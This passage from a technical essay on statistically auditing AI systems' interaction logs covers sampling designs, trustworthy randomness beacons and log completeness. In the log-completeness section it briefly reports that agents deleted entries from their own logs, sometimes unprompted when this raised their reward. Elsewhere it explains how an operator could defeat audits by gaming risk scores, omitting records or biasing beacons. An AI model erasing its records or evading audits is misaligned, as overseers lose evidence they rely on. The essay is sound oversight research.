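where S_h is the standard deviation within group h. For a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate p_h, this is √(p_h(1 − p_h)). In the example, N_h × S_h is about 891 for the flagged group and 4,450 for the rest, so the flagged group should get about 17% of the readings, or 1,670. The standard error of the estimated total falls from about 100 failures to 52. Uniform sampling would need about 35,000 readings to be as precise.

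The table compares several ways of dividing 10,000 readings. The third column shows what happens if the operator keeps every failure out of the flagged group.

| Readings in the flagged group | Detection if it contains 80 of the 100 failures | Detection if all 100 are elsewhere | Standard error of the total when 80 are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (its proportional share) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 99 |
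| 500 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 60 |
| 1,670 | above 0.999 | 0.57 | 52 |
| 5,000 | above 0.999 | 0.40 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | no valid estimate |

The auditor loses almost nothing by moving 400 readings into the flagged group, even if the classifier is useless, but moving all of them there lets the operator escape detection completely. The auditor should therefore give every interaction in the log a minimum chance of selection, whatever its score.

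Aiming the sample at flagged interactions doesn't lower the upper bound on failures when the auditor finds none, unless the auditor trusts the classifier. If the auditor reads 500 flagged and 9,500 other interactions and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 310 failures. This is slightly worse than the 300 from a uniform sample, because every failure might be among the unflagged interactions, which the auditor samples at a lower rate.

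An auditor who could trust the classifier would have far fewer interactions to read. At a rate of one in 100,000, the log contains ten failures, and a uniform sample needs 259,000 readings for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor knew that the classifier flags at least eight of the ten, about 3,100 readings in the flagged group would be enough. But the auditor can establish that only by looking for failures among the unflagged interactions, where they are hardest to find. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) discusses the same problem for social media companies that have to report what share of violations their moderation catches. It proposes stratified sampling to make the estimate practical.

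### A separate probability for each interaction

Importance sampling replaces the groups with a separate selection probability for each interaction. The auditor counts each sampled failure as one divided by its selection probability, so a failure that had a 2% chance of selection counts as 50. Ideally, an interaction's selection probability would be proportional to the chance that it is a failure. Nobody knows those chances, so auditors use risk scores instead.

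Pinterest has run such a system every day for more than a year, to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it works. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε),

where the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. Compared with sampling by views alone, this increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas.

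Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score that gets worse over time. Severe deterioration made the confidence interval 63% wider but left the bias below 0.3%. Relying too heavily on a good score did more damage. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the few violations with low scores received very large weights. Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

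Kim and colleagues show how much importance sampling can help when failures cluster. They created about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, and gave them to three small language models. In one problem, 82% of one model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their algorithm starts by sampling uniformly, then shifts probability over ten rounds towards the values that occur in the failures it finds.

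In the best case, the method reduced the number of samples needed for the same precision by a factor of 156 compared with uniform sampling, though many of the other reductions were only by factors of one to five. These figures are for a final sampling distribution that was 10% uniform. With a 50% uniform share, the best-case reduction was still by a factor of 83, so a large uniform share need not remove the benefit. The method gains little when failures are spread evenly. It also relies on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a computer can rarely check a chatbot's medical advice.

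Liu and colleagues got smaller gains on four standard benchmarks. To predict where a stronger model would fail, they had a cheap model answer every question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers differed. With 70 human-checked answers, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer checked answers for the same precision. Two versions of importance sampling did no better than uniform sampling, because the stronger model sometimes did poorly on questions where the cheap one was confident, and those questions got very large weights.

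In the grouped version, Liu and colleagues added 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation. The estimate itself can't exceed 0.5, so no group's sampling rate could be much more than 1.7 times another's. This limited the gain from a good guess as well as the damage from a bad one.

Other recent methods study the model directly, so they require access to it and estimate what it might do rather than what a log contains. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that importance sampling with 1,000 answers per query mostly agreed with ordinary sampling that used 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal signals to devote more computation to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper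 Evaluation* (2026) warns that searching the possible inputs by importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest behaviours and so estimates their probability as zero, which can be misleading.

### Letting earlier results steer the sample

In adaptive sampling, the auditor uses the results so far to decide which logs to read next. For instance, after finding three failures among questions about children's medicines, the auditor can raise the selection probability for similar questions.

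The auditor must fix each item's selection probability before anyone reviews the item. A failure with probability q of selection counts as 1/q failures when drawn, so it contributes q × 1/q = 1 on average. This works only if q is the probability used in the draw. Suppose an auditor draws a failure that had a 5% chance of selection, reads it, and decides it looked so risky that any sensible plan would have included it. If the auditor then records its probability as 1, it will count as one failure instead of 20. The auditor may use all earlier results to set q, but not the item's own result.

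A public draw can enforce this order. The auditor publishes the probabilities for the next batch, waits for a new beacon value and then draws. In the protocol with a number for each interaction, the auditor could sample flagged interactions whose numbers fall in the lowest 5% of the range and unflagged ones whose numbers fall in the lowest 0.96%. Each further batch requires another beacon value and gives the operator another hint about what the auditor is looking for.

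*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents an adaptive method for estimating what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. The auditor updates the error bound after reviewing each transaction and stops when the bound is narrow enough. Ideally, the probability of selecting a transaction is proportional to the amount misstated in it. Since the auditor doesn't know that amount beforehand, the basic version uses the transaction's reported value instead. For an AI agent, the value could be the size of a refund or payment.

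In 500 trials on simulated accounts with a mixture of large and small transactions, the auditor stopped once a 95% interval was at most five percentage points wide. With the basic bounds, uniform sampling required the auditor to review every transaction. Sampling by value let the auditor stop much earlier, and multiplying the value by a risk score within 10% of the truth reduced the number of reviews further.

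That last improvement requires the auditor to know how accurate the scores are. Otherwise the calculation has to allow for the worst case, which makes the interval very wide. Shekhar and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses the scores only to adjust the estimate, not to choose which items are drawn. After each draw, it compares the item's score with the average score that the draw should produce. The difference is zero on average, so adding or subtracting a multiple of it causes no bias, but doing so reduces the random variation in the estimate if scores and errors rise together. The method estimates the best multiple from earlier reviews and reduces it towards zero if the scores prove uninformative. In simulations with 200 transactions, good scores substantially reduced the number of reviews needed.

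An auditor with no scores can start with a small pilot sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) takes ten items from each group, estimates each group's standard deviation and allocates the remaining reviews among the groups by Neyman's rule. It adds half a correct answer and half an incorrect one to each group's pilot results, so that a group with no errors in the pilot doesn't get an estimated standard deviation of zero and too few further reviews.

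A pilot of ten items is too small when failures are rare. In the running example, 0.8% of interactions in the flagged group are failures, so a pilot of ten from that group would contain none 92% of the time. Both groups would then appear equally safe, and the auditor would go back to sampling them in proportion to their size. To have a 95% chance of including at least one failure from the flagged group, the pilot would need about 370 interactions from it.

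### Finding failures and measuring their rate

The best sample for finding failures may be useless for measuring how common they are. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 interactions are flagged, and an auditor reads all the flagged ones and finds 80 failures. The auditor can help get those failures fixed, but has learned nothing about the other 990,000 interactions.

The US Internal Revenue Service uses separate sets of audits to estimate unpaid tax and to recover it. For the estimate, it audits about 15,000 tax returns a year, chosen by stratified random sampling. To recover money, it audits returns that look suspicious. It doesn't use the second set to estimate underreported income, but it does use the random audits to train a model that picks suspicious returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), written in collaboration with the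 agency, used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one programme could do both jobs.

Choosing the tax returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave a substantially biased estimate of the average. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. Henderson and colleagues developed a method that groups returns by predicted risk, selects more often from the riskier groups and chooses at random within each group. It recovered about as much money as the other methods and gave an unbiased but less precise estimate.

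The operator's existing verdicts are a poor substitute for a random sample. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) explains that a platform may first review the videos with the highest suspicion scores, to remove bad ones quickly, which leaves many low-scoring videos without a verdict. Grouping the videos by score and reweighting the groups removes the resulting bias if reviewed and unreviewed videos with the same score are equally likely to be bad. An operator that chooses which items to review can easily break that condition.

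Auditors can still investigate complaints and hunches. *Checking election outcome accuracy* (2009) argues that an election audit should add suspicious-looking units to its random sample. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that auditors can account for these deliberate choices rigorously by treating the errors already found as known. In a log, the auditor would count each failure among the hand-picked interactions once, then add an estimate of the failures among the remaining interactions, based on a random sample.

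Selective auditing has another aim, which is to correct most failures before they do harm. In the simplest algorithm from Gibbs and colleagues, a human reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and spot-checks the others with probability γ. If a spot-check finds an error, the threshold rises and humans review more. An error below the threshold lowers it slightly. The share of errors that escape review stays within

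(1/η + 1/γ) / n

of the target, where n is the expected number of errors and η controls how far the threshold moves at each step. This holds even if an adversary supplies the scores and adapts them to past audits.

With a spot-check rate of 1% and 100 failures, though, the 1/γ term alone allows a deviation of 100%, which makes the guarantee uninformative. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that their main guarantee may be weak when errors are rare. Errors were common in their two safety tests, where 30% and 21% of the answers were unsafe.

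### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

Near misses may reveal something about a failure that is too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply on the five-hundredth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful answer to a query that query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger.

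If we write the riskiest query's probability as 10^(−x), each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies x by roughly the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^(−4), so x has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, x will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, giving probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017. In practice, the researchers fit the pattern to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

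Tests of the forecasts used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries generated for each. When 900 queries were used to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of this kind, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a system seem safer than it is.

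The method assumes that future queries resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. An auditor could use the method by taking a random sample of logged requests and sending each one to the system hundreds of times, but that much repetition would be hard to disguise as ordinary use. The forecast also applies only to the current system, so it can't replace a count of the failures in last month's log.

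### How an operator can mislead the auditor

An operator that supplies the risk scores can give low scores to the interactions it wants to hide. The random floor limits the damage, as the table shows, but an operator that also defines the groups can get around a badly designed floor. Suppose the auditor promises to read 500 interactions from the flagged group, and the operator expands that group to 500,000 interactions, including all 100 failures. The auditor then reads only 0.1% of the group and has a 0.10 probability of detecting at least one failure, compared with 0.63 under uniform sampling.

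The floor must therefore be a minimum sampling rate for every interaction, not a number of readings for each group. A simple way to do this is to draw 9,500 interactions uniformly from the whole log and use the other 500 readings wherever failures seem likely. With the original classifier, this detects a failure with probability 0.99. Even with the worst choice of scores or groups, the probability is about 0.61, which is about two percentage points lower than with a fully uniform sample.

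Weighting can't reveal what happens in a group the auditor never samples. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company samples more heavily where violations are more likely, but doesn't sample every part of its services for every type of violation. Its estimates cover areas with more than 90% of views and leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. Meta discloses these exclusions, and there are privacy reasons for leaving out private messages. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has also begun using AI to help measure violations. An outside auditor would have to test the AI's judgements as well as the sampling.

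The auditor can avoid relying on the operator's scores by building its own classifier, but the operator may learn to predict what it flags. In the running example, the auditor is about five times as likely to request a flagged interaction as any other, so the operator could train an imitation of the classifier on the requests from a few audits and use it to filter its system's answers. If this blocked the 80 flagged failures, users would be safer, but the remaining 20 would all be ones the classifier misses. The auditor's 500 targeted readings would find none of them, and the probability of detection would fall to about 0.18.

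The auditor can score the log after the operator has committed to it, so that the operator can't fit its records to the scores. The auditor then publishes a commitment to the scores, and the beacon value determines the sample. After the operator hands over the records, the auditor reveals the scores so that others can check the draw. Revealing the scores also shows the operator how the classifier behaves, so the auditor has to keep changing the classifier. Private information retrieval could hide which records the auditor requests, but each lookup would take more computing.

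Scoring also gives users less privacy, because a classifier has to process every interaction in the log. Running the classifier on the auditor's computers means the operator has to send out the whole log, while running it on the operator's computers lets the operator copy the classifier. Scores based only on metadata, such as an interaction's length and date, expose less but probably predict failures less well.

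Finally, a failure may span several interactions that each look harmless. A user might ask for a dangerous procedure one step at a time, or the operator's log might record each action in an agent's task as a separate interaction. If a failure consists of ten pieces, a 1% random sample has only a 0.4% chance of containing two or more of them. A classifier that scores each piece separately may not flag any of them.

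The auditor can instead sample whole tasks or accounts. Dobi and colleagues suggest a two-stage design for measuring how many users saw harmful content, which samples users and then some of the items they saw. To find failures split across interactions, the auditor would have to read everything from each chosen account. If the million interactions came from 50,000 accounts with 20 each, reading 10,000 interactions would cover 500 accounts, and the auditor would have a 1% chance of reading all of a failure split within one account.

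Sampling whole accounts works badly when most failures come from a few of them. If all 100 failures came from five accounts, the probability of finding at least one would fall from 0.63 to about 0.05. Reading someone's entire history is also more intrusive than reading one exchange. And if a user splits a task across several accounts, the auditor can link the parts only with payment or device records, which the operator controls.

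## Which source of random numbers can be trusted

Uniform and targeted samples both need a random draw, and designers disagree about whom to trust for it. Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, says an attacker must not be able to predict, manipulate or block the values from a public source of randomness. Outsiders also need a way to check afterwards that a value is genuine.

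An operator that can predict the random value can do as much damage as one that can manipulate it. If it knows tomorrow's value, it can prepare many versions of its log, each with one salt changed, and privately compute the sample each would produce. A rule of one registration per log doesn't prevent this, because the operator registers only the version with the sample it likes best. In a log of a million interactions with 1,000 failures, a fair sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain at least one failure. An operator that knew the value in advance would need to try about 23,000 versions to find a sample with none, which would take a laptop roughly an hour.

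### Dice and sealed envelopes

Dice are the simplest source. Election-audit researchers have recommended them because anyone can watch a roll without knowing mathematics. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, 2008) describes the usual proposal. Officials number the precincts, voting machines or ballots and roll one ten-sided die for each digit of the total. With several thousand precincts they need four dice, and a roll of 7, 3, 2 and 3 selects precinct 7,323. They roll again for each further precinct.

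Calandrino and colleagues object that watching a roll doesn't prove it fair. An official might swap in a loaded die, or put glue on one face and rub it off afterwards. Even one bad die can keep many records out of the sample. Suppose an auditor rolls six ten-sided dice to pick from a log of a million interactions, and one die never shows a number below five. The dice can then never pick any of the 5^6, or 15,625, interactions whose numbers contain only the digits 0 to 4. An operator can hide its failures among these without knowing which digit the bad die will decide. Dice are also slow. At five seconds a roll, choosing 10,000 interactions would take almost 14 hours.

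Calandrino and colleagues would use dice only to make a seed, which a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator expands into as many numbers as the audit needs. The same seed always gives the same numbers, but nobody can predict them without it. Each participant, such as a candidate or a party official, privately rolls five dice ten times, writes down the 50 digits, seals the sheet in an envelope and puts it in a transparent locked box. Officials later open all the envelopes in public, and a computer combines the digits into the seed. Anyone can copy the sheets and repeat the calculation, so nobody has to trust the computer.

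One honest participant is enough to make the seed unpredictable, provided nobody sees that participant's sheet early. The box also prevents participants from withdrawing their envelopes after seeing what the others rolled. A participant could still write a digit that might be a 1 or a 7, then argue for whichever reading gives the better sample. To prevent this, Calandrino and colleagues suggest sheets with bubbles to fill in.

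An unclear list can cause the same trouble as an unclear digit, so Calandrino and colleagues, like Eastlake, want the numbering settled in advance. Risk-limiting audits check enough ballots to limit the chance of confirming a wrong election result. They use a ballot manifest, which lists the ballots and where to find them. Karamuk and colleagues note that officials fix the manifest before the draw. The committed log serves the same purpose in an AI audit.

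### A beacon run by one institution

NIST started its beacon partly because the cryptographer Ronald Rivest pointed out that public randomness could help people audit voting machines. The beacon publishes 512 random bits every minute, with a timestamp, a sequence number, a signature and the hash of the previous value. The hashes would expose any later change to an old value.

An insider at a randomness beacon can interfere with the next random value it publishes. NIST's *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a draft from 2019, describes several such attacks. A corrupted program could replace its random inputs with an encrypted counter, which would look random to everyone except an accomplice with the key. The program could also try many inputs before each release and keep the one it preferred. At about a million attempts a minute, it could give the output a property that only one value in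 a million has by chance. An insider working with the operator of an AI system could use this to keep about 1,380 failures in a log of a million interactions out of a sample of 10,000.

Syta, Jovanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Bias-Resistant Distributed Randomness*, object that users have to trust NIST's beacon. They point to the scandal over Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized and that many cryptographers believe contained a back door for the National Security Agency. NIST also still calls the beacon a prototype, a beta version and "work in progress" on its page, last updated in February 2025. It had planned to finish the 2019 reference in 2022, but still listed it as a draft in that update.

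The University of Chile runs a similar beacon, which mixes hardware randomness with earthquake data, radio broadcasts, tweets and values from the Ethereum blockchain. According to *Why Me?*, an article about the project, Chile's comptroller general developed a pilot that used the beacon to choose which public officials to audit. Without a draw that others could check, the office could be accused of political persecution.

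NIST suggests combining two beacons to depend less on either one. Each beacon's output includes a commitment to a random number that the beacon will reveal a minute later. The user collects both commitments, waits for both numbers and hashes everything together. The resulting seed is unpredictable as long as at least one of the beacons is honest.

The other safeguard, described in NIST's *Applications*, is to add a secret number, which the user commits to before the draw and reveals afterwards. Someone running a dishonest beacon then can't predict the seed. In an audit of an AI system, the auditor should hold the secret, because an operator that held it could share it with an accomplice at the beacon.

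Both methods let someone back out. A dishonest beacon that sees the other beacon's number first can claim a breakdown instead of revealing its own, and NIST's procedure then abandons the attempt. An auditor can likewise refuse to reveal the secret.

### The advantage of contributing last

The same weakness affects any scheme in which several parties commit to random numbers, reveal them and combine them. The last party to reveal knows all the other numbers, so it can calculate the outcome before deciding whether to reveal its own. Syta and colleagues distinguish an unbiased output from an unbiasable one. Every completed run may give a fair value, but a party that can force a restart can keep restarting until it likes the result.

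In Karamuk and colleagues' example, a 10% sample of 1,000 items misses all ten bad ones with probability 0.35. If an accomplice of the operator can discard one value and take another, the operator in effect gets two draws, and its chance of escape rises to

1 − 0.65² ≈ 0.58.

Ethereum's randomness mechanism, RANDAO, gives its last contributors this kind of choice. Validators, Ethereum's participants, deposit money as a stake and take turns adding blocks of transactions. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) explains that each epoch consists of 32 slots of 12 seconds. The validator in each slot signs the epoch number, hashes the signature and mixes the hash into the running random value. Each validator's key permits only one valid signature of that number, so the validator can't choose what to contribute, but it can skip its turn. Someone who controls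 the last k slots can therefore choose among 2^k values.

| Last slots controlled | Values to choose from | Chance of escape with 10 bad items | Chance of escape with 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.999 | 0.070 |

A validator with 1% of the total stake controls the last slot of about one epoch in 100, or roughly two a day. Ethereum assigns the slots more than six minutes ahead, so an operator that could choose when to hold its audit would only have to wait for such an epoch. The operator can't do this if the auditor sets the schedule.

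One percent of the stake is worth about $800 million, based on Alpturer and colleagues' figure for the total, but an operator could pay someone else to interfere. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a contract through which validators can auction the choice of whether to publish their contributions. Bidders specify which contributions they want published or withheld, and the validator receives the winning bidder's money after proving that it complied.

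A validator that skips its turn loses the reward for that block. Bonneau cites *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) as evidence that skipping can still be profitable, because a better random value can win the validator more slots later. Alpturer and colleagues calculate penalties that would make honesty the most profitable strategy, but they count only what a validator can earn on Ethereum, and an AI company might value a clean audit far more than that. Bonneau argues more generally that an attacker's possible gain is hard to limit when a beacon serves several purposes.

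The hash of a Bitcoin block has a similar flaw. A miner who finds a block with an unfavourable hash can discard it, giving up the reward, and the next block will supply a new value. Karamuk and colleagues require a beacon for which no one can produce a second valid value in the same round. Neither blockchain source meets that condition.

### Making the last contributor wait

With a delay function, the last contributor can still influence the random number but can't see the effect until it is too late to choose differently. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026), which proposes a beacon that uses market data, defines the verifiable version. The calculation takes a set number of steps, and extra computers don't shorten it because each step needs the result of the previous one. It also produces a proof that lets anyone check the answer quickly.

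Suppose anyone may submit a number between 11:59 and noon, and a delay function then takes an hour to turn the combined numbers into the final value. A party that submits at the last second can't know whether its number helps or hurts. The result remains unpredictable at noon even if only one contributor was honest. Bonneau reports a recent proof that any beacon designed to withstand a dishonest majority needs some form of delay function.

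The protection depends on how fast an attacker's hardware is. With chips that finish in 30 seconds, an attacker could collect the other numbers, test thousands of candidates for its own number on thousands of chips, and submit the best one before noon. A chip that takes six minutes is too slow for this, but its owner would still learn the result 54 minutes before everyone else. The operator must therefore commit to its log before submissions close.

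The blockchain Chia has used a delay function since 2021. Bonneau warns that these functions rely on relatively new mathematical assumptions and that somebody has to run the slow calculation for everyone else.

### A group signature with one possible value

The drand beacon removes the last contributor's choice as long as most of its operators are honest. The operators call themselves the League of Entropy and include, according to drand, the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and University College London. Bonneau reported in March 2025 that the network had 20 nodes, any 11 of which could produce the next value.

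The nodes jointly own a signing key that none of them holds. To see how, take a threshold of two nodes and a key of 7. The setup hides the key in a line, p(z) = 7 + 4z, and gives each node one point on it. Node 1 gets p(1) = 11, node 2 gets 15 and node 3 gets 19. One point reveals nothing about where the line meets z = 0, but any two points determine it:

2 × 11 − 15 = 7, and 1.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 19 = 7.

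For a threshold of 11, the setup uses a curve that takes 11 points to determine. The real calculation also uses arithmetic with remainders and very large numbers.

The nodes must sign without pooling their shares, since anyone who saw the whole key could predict every later value. *Beyond Leaderless* (2026) gives the formula. Everyone hashes the round number to a point H on an elliptic curve, a structure in which raising H to a power is easy but recovering the power is infeasible. Node i has the share x_i and publishes H^(x_i). Anyone can then combine enough of these partial signatures:

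signature = product of (H^(x_i))^(λ_i) = H^x,

where x is the group's key and the λ_i are the multipliers that recover the key from the points, such as 2 and −1 above. In the small example, nodes 1 and 2 publish H^11 and H^15, and (H^11)² / H^15 = H^7. Nodes 1 and 3 also produce H^7. Hashing this signature gives the random value.

If a node withholds its partial signature to avoid an unwanted value, the others will still produce the same value. Anyone can use the public keys to check each partial signature and the final one.

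If 11 of the 20 beacon operators colluded, they could calculate every future value, and if 10 refused to take part, the beacon would stop. Bonneau describes the design as one that a dishonest majority can predict or stall but not manipulate. This gives an audit little protection, because an AI system's operator who knows the values in advance can search for a favourable version of its log without leaving a trace.

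Drawing the operators from different countries and industries makes collusion less likely. The operators periodically replace their shares so that a thief can't combine shares stolen before and after the change. League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, a grant page, schedules this work for every quarter of 2026. The key stays the same, so 11 old shares from one period would still reveal it.

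Interruptions have been less of a problem. League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed no downtime on the main network in the 90 days to February 28, 2026. Quicknet, the version that NoCherry uses, had been running since August 2023 (drand, 2023). A 45-minute outage in February 2024 affected only test networks (Romailler, 2024, *Retro on the drand testnet outage of Feb 21, 2024*). By comparison, a service that the Algorand Foundation runs alone stopped for about 23 minutes after a configuration change (Algorand Foundation, *Brief Randomness Beacon availability incident*).

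If the log is already fixed, a short beacon outage only delays the sample. A network's retirement matters more to an audit programme that has to last for years. In *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*, drand gave users of an older network a deadline for moving to quicknet. The audit's rules should name a successor beacon in advance so that the operator can't choose one later.

### Random numbers from entangled photons

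The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy) uses a quantum experiment to show that its raw values could not have existed beforehand. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature*, June 2025) describes the system. A laser creates pairs of entangled photons, which travel to two stations 110 metres apart. Each station randomly picks one of two angles for measuring its photon and records the result before light could carry information about the other station's choice.

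If photons carried fixed instructions from the start, their results could match only up to a certain limit. The measured agreement exceeds this limit, so nobody could have known all the results in advance. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that no signal travels faster than light, that the angles are chosen independently of the equipment, and that the instruments record accurately.

NIST runs 15 million trials in about a minute, posts a hash of the data and sends the data to the University of Colorado Boulder. The university checks that the data contain enough randomness and publicly commits to using the next drand value. It then combines the data with that value to produce 512 almost perfectly random bits. Each party keeps a chain of hashes that includes entries from the others' chains, so no party can rewrite its own records unnoticed.

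In the beacon's first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts to produce a value succeeded. That is an average of 186 values a day, most of which took three and a half to five and a half minutes each. The beacon could not have supported an hourly audit, because the experiment stopped for about seven hours a day while the detectors' cooling equipment cycled.

In Nature Asia (2025), the physicist Peter Brown says that an outsider would have to tamper with the measurements and the hash chains at several sites at once to manipulate the output undetected. Insiders are harder to exclude, because someone far away can check the hashes but not that the photons ever existed. NIST describes the assurance from such experiments as internal to the people who run them. Using drand's value makes invented data harder to exploit. Fair dice are unpredictable enough for auditors, so this division of work among several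 parties is probably more useful to them than the physics.

### An annual audit and an hourly one

These sources differ in how many people have to be dishonest before the draw fails.

| Source | Who could predict or steer the draw | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Dice that pick each item | One official with a doctored die | One official who refuses to roll |
| Sealed dice rolls combined into a seed | All participants together, or someone who reads the sheets early | Whoever guards the box |
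| NIST's beacon | One well-placed insider or intruder | The same person |
| RANDAO | Whoever controls an epoch's last slot, or pays its holder | No single validator |
| Delay function | Someone with much faster hardware | Nobody, if anyone honest runs the calculation |
| drand | 11 of 20 operators, who could predict but not steer | Ten of 20 operators |
| CURBy | Insiders who invent measurements, probably with help from drand's operators | NIST, the university or ten drand operators |

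People who prefer simple methods argue that the public will trust a draw it can watch. Calandrino and colleagues cite a proposal to outlaw pseudorandom generators in election audits. They reply that most voters don't understand an audit's statistics either and rely on independent experts to vouch for them.

For an occasional audit, the two sides can largely agree to use dice to make the seed. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI and the publishers could each have brought a sealed sheet of digits rolled with dice to the courtroom after OpenAI had fixed its list of conversations. Each side would have needed to trust only its own dice, and neither would have depended on a remote network that might be down that day.

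An hourly audit would need 8,760 such meetings a year. A single yearly meeting can't replace them, because an operator that knew the year's seed could predict every later draw. A continuous audit therefore needs a beacon. A threshold beacon such as drand is the best fit, because it publishes new random numbers often and no single operator controls it.

Dice can still add protection. An auditor could roll them in private once a month, expand the digits into a separate secret for each hour, and publish commitments to all the secrets. After each beacon value appeared, the auditor would reveal that hour's secret and hash the two together to get the seed. To know a draw in advance, the AI system's operator would need help from the auditor and 11 of drand's operators. If the auditor withheld a secret, that hour's sample would be lost, and everyone would see that the auditor was responsible.

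## Whether the log is complete

A fair draw can select only the records that the operator put on the list. In the log of a million interactions with 100 failures, a random sample of 10,000 includes at least one failure with probability 0.63. If the operator leaves out 90 of the failures before committing to the log, that probability falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.10, even if the commitment and the draw both work perfectly.

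Omissions also limit what an auditor can conclude from a clean sample. The upper bound of about 300 failures still holds for the listed interactions, but a bound on everything the system did must count every interaction that could be missing as a failure. If 5,000 might be missing, the bound rises to about 5,300. The auditor therefore needs evidence of how many interactions took place, from a source the operator doesn't control.

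### How interactions go missing

Some interactions are missing from the log. Engineers may record only part of the traffic to save storage, and the software that forwards records can lose some when it crashes. An AI agent may also remove evidence of its actions. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and also unprompted when deletion raised their reward.

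The law leaves room for gaps in the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The duty starts in December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and in August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding breaches of the Act, flags logging that is manual or covers only a sample, and compares an operator's stated retention period with the six-month minimum. These checks can find a careless operator, but they can't detect when an operator's practice differs from its documents.

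Operators also delete interactions after recording them. Users ask for this, as some ChatGPT users have, and some business customers have contracts that require the operator to retain nothing. These reasons are legitimate, but an auditor who arrives later can't see any failures in the deleted interactions.

An operator can also alter a record before committing to the log. If it corrects a wrong drug dose in the stored answer, the hash will match the corrected version.

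Finally, some traffic may go through a system that is not connected to the log, such as a backup data centre, a version sold under another brand, or a model that only the company's staff use.

Zhao distinguishes integrity, which means that nobody changed the records after writing them, from completeness, which means that the records captured every action. Signatures and hash chains protect integrity, but an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in a chain. Under Zhao's rules, one proven violation contradicts a claim that every action met a policy. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the log is complete and that each action complied. Without evidence of completeness, the claim is undecidable even if the log shows no violations.

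### Receipts that users can check

Users can help check the log because they know about interactions the operator might prefer to leave out. With each answer, the operator would send a receipt containing the time and a salted hash of the exchange, signed with the operator's key. The user's software would recompute the hash to confirm that the receipt matches what appeared on the screen. Once the operator published the Merkle root for that hour, the software would request the neighbouring hashes that connect the receipt to the root. This proof would take up less than a kilobyte, even for an hour of ChatGPT's traffic.

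If the operator can't supply the proof, the user has a signed statement that the exchange took place and a published root that doesn't include it. The auditor can verify both without seeing the conversation. Receipts also expose a record the operator altered before committing to it, because the altered record has a different hash. They add little overhead to a system like the one Guo and colleagues propose, which already returns a commitment with every answer.

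Receipts work only if enough people check them. Suppose the operator omits u interactions, and each has an independent chance r of belonging to a user who verifies. The chance that all the omissions pass unseen is

(1 − r)^u.

| Chance that the user verifies | 10 omissions pass unseen | 90 omissions pass unseen | 1,000 omissions pass unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.40 | below 0.001 |
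| 5% | 0.60 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

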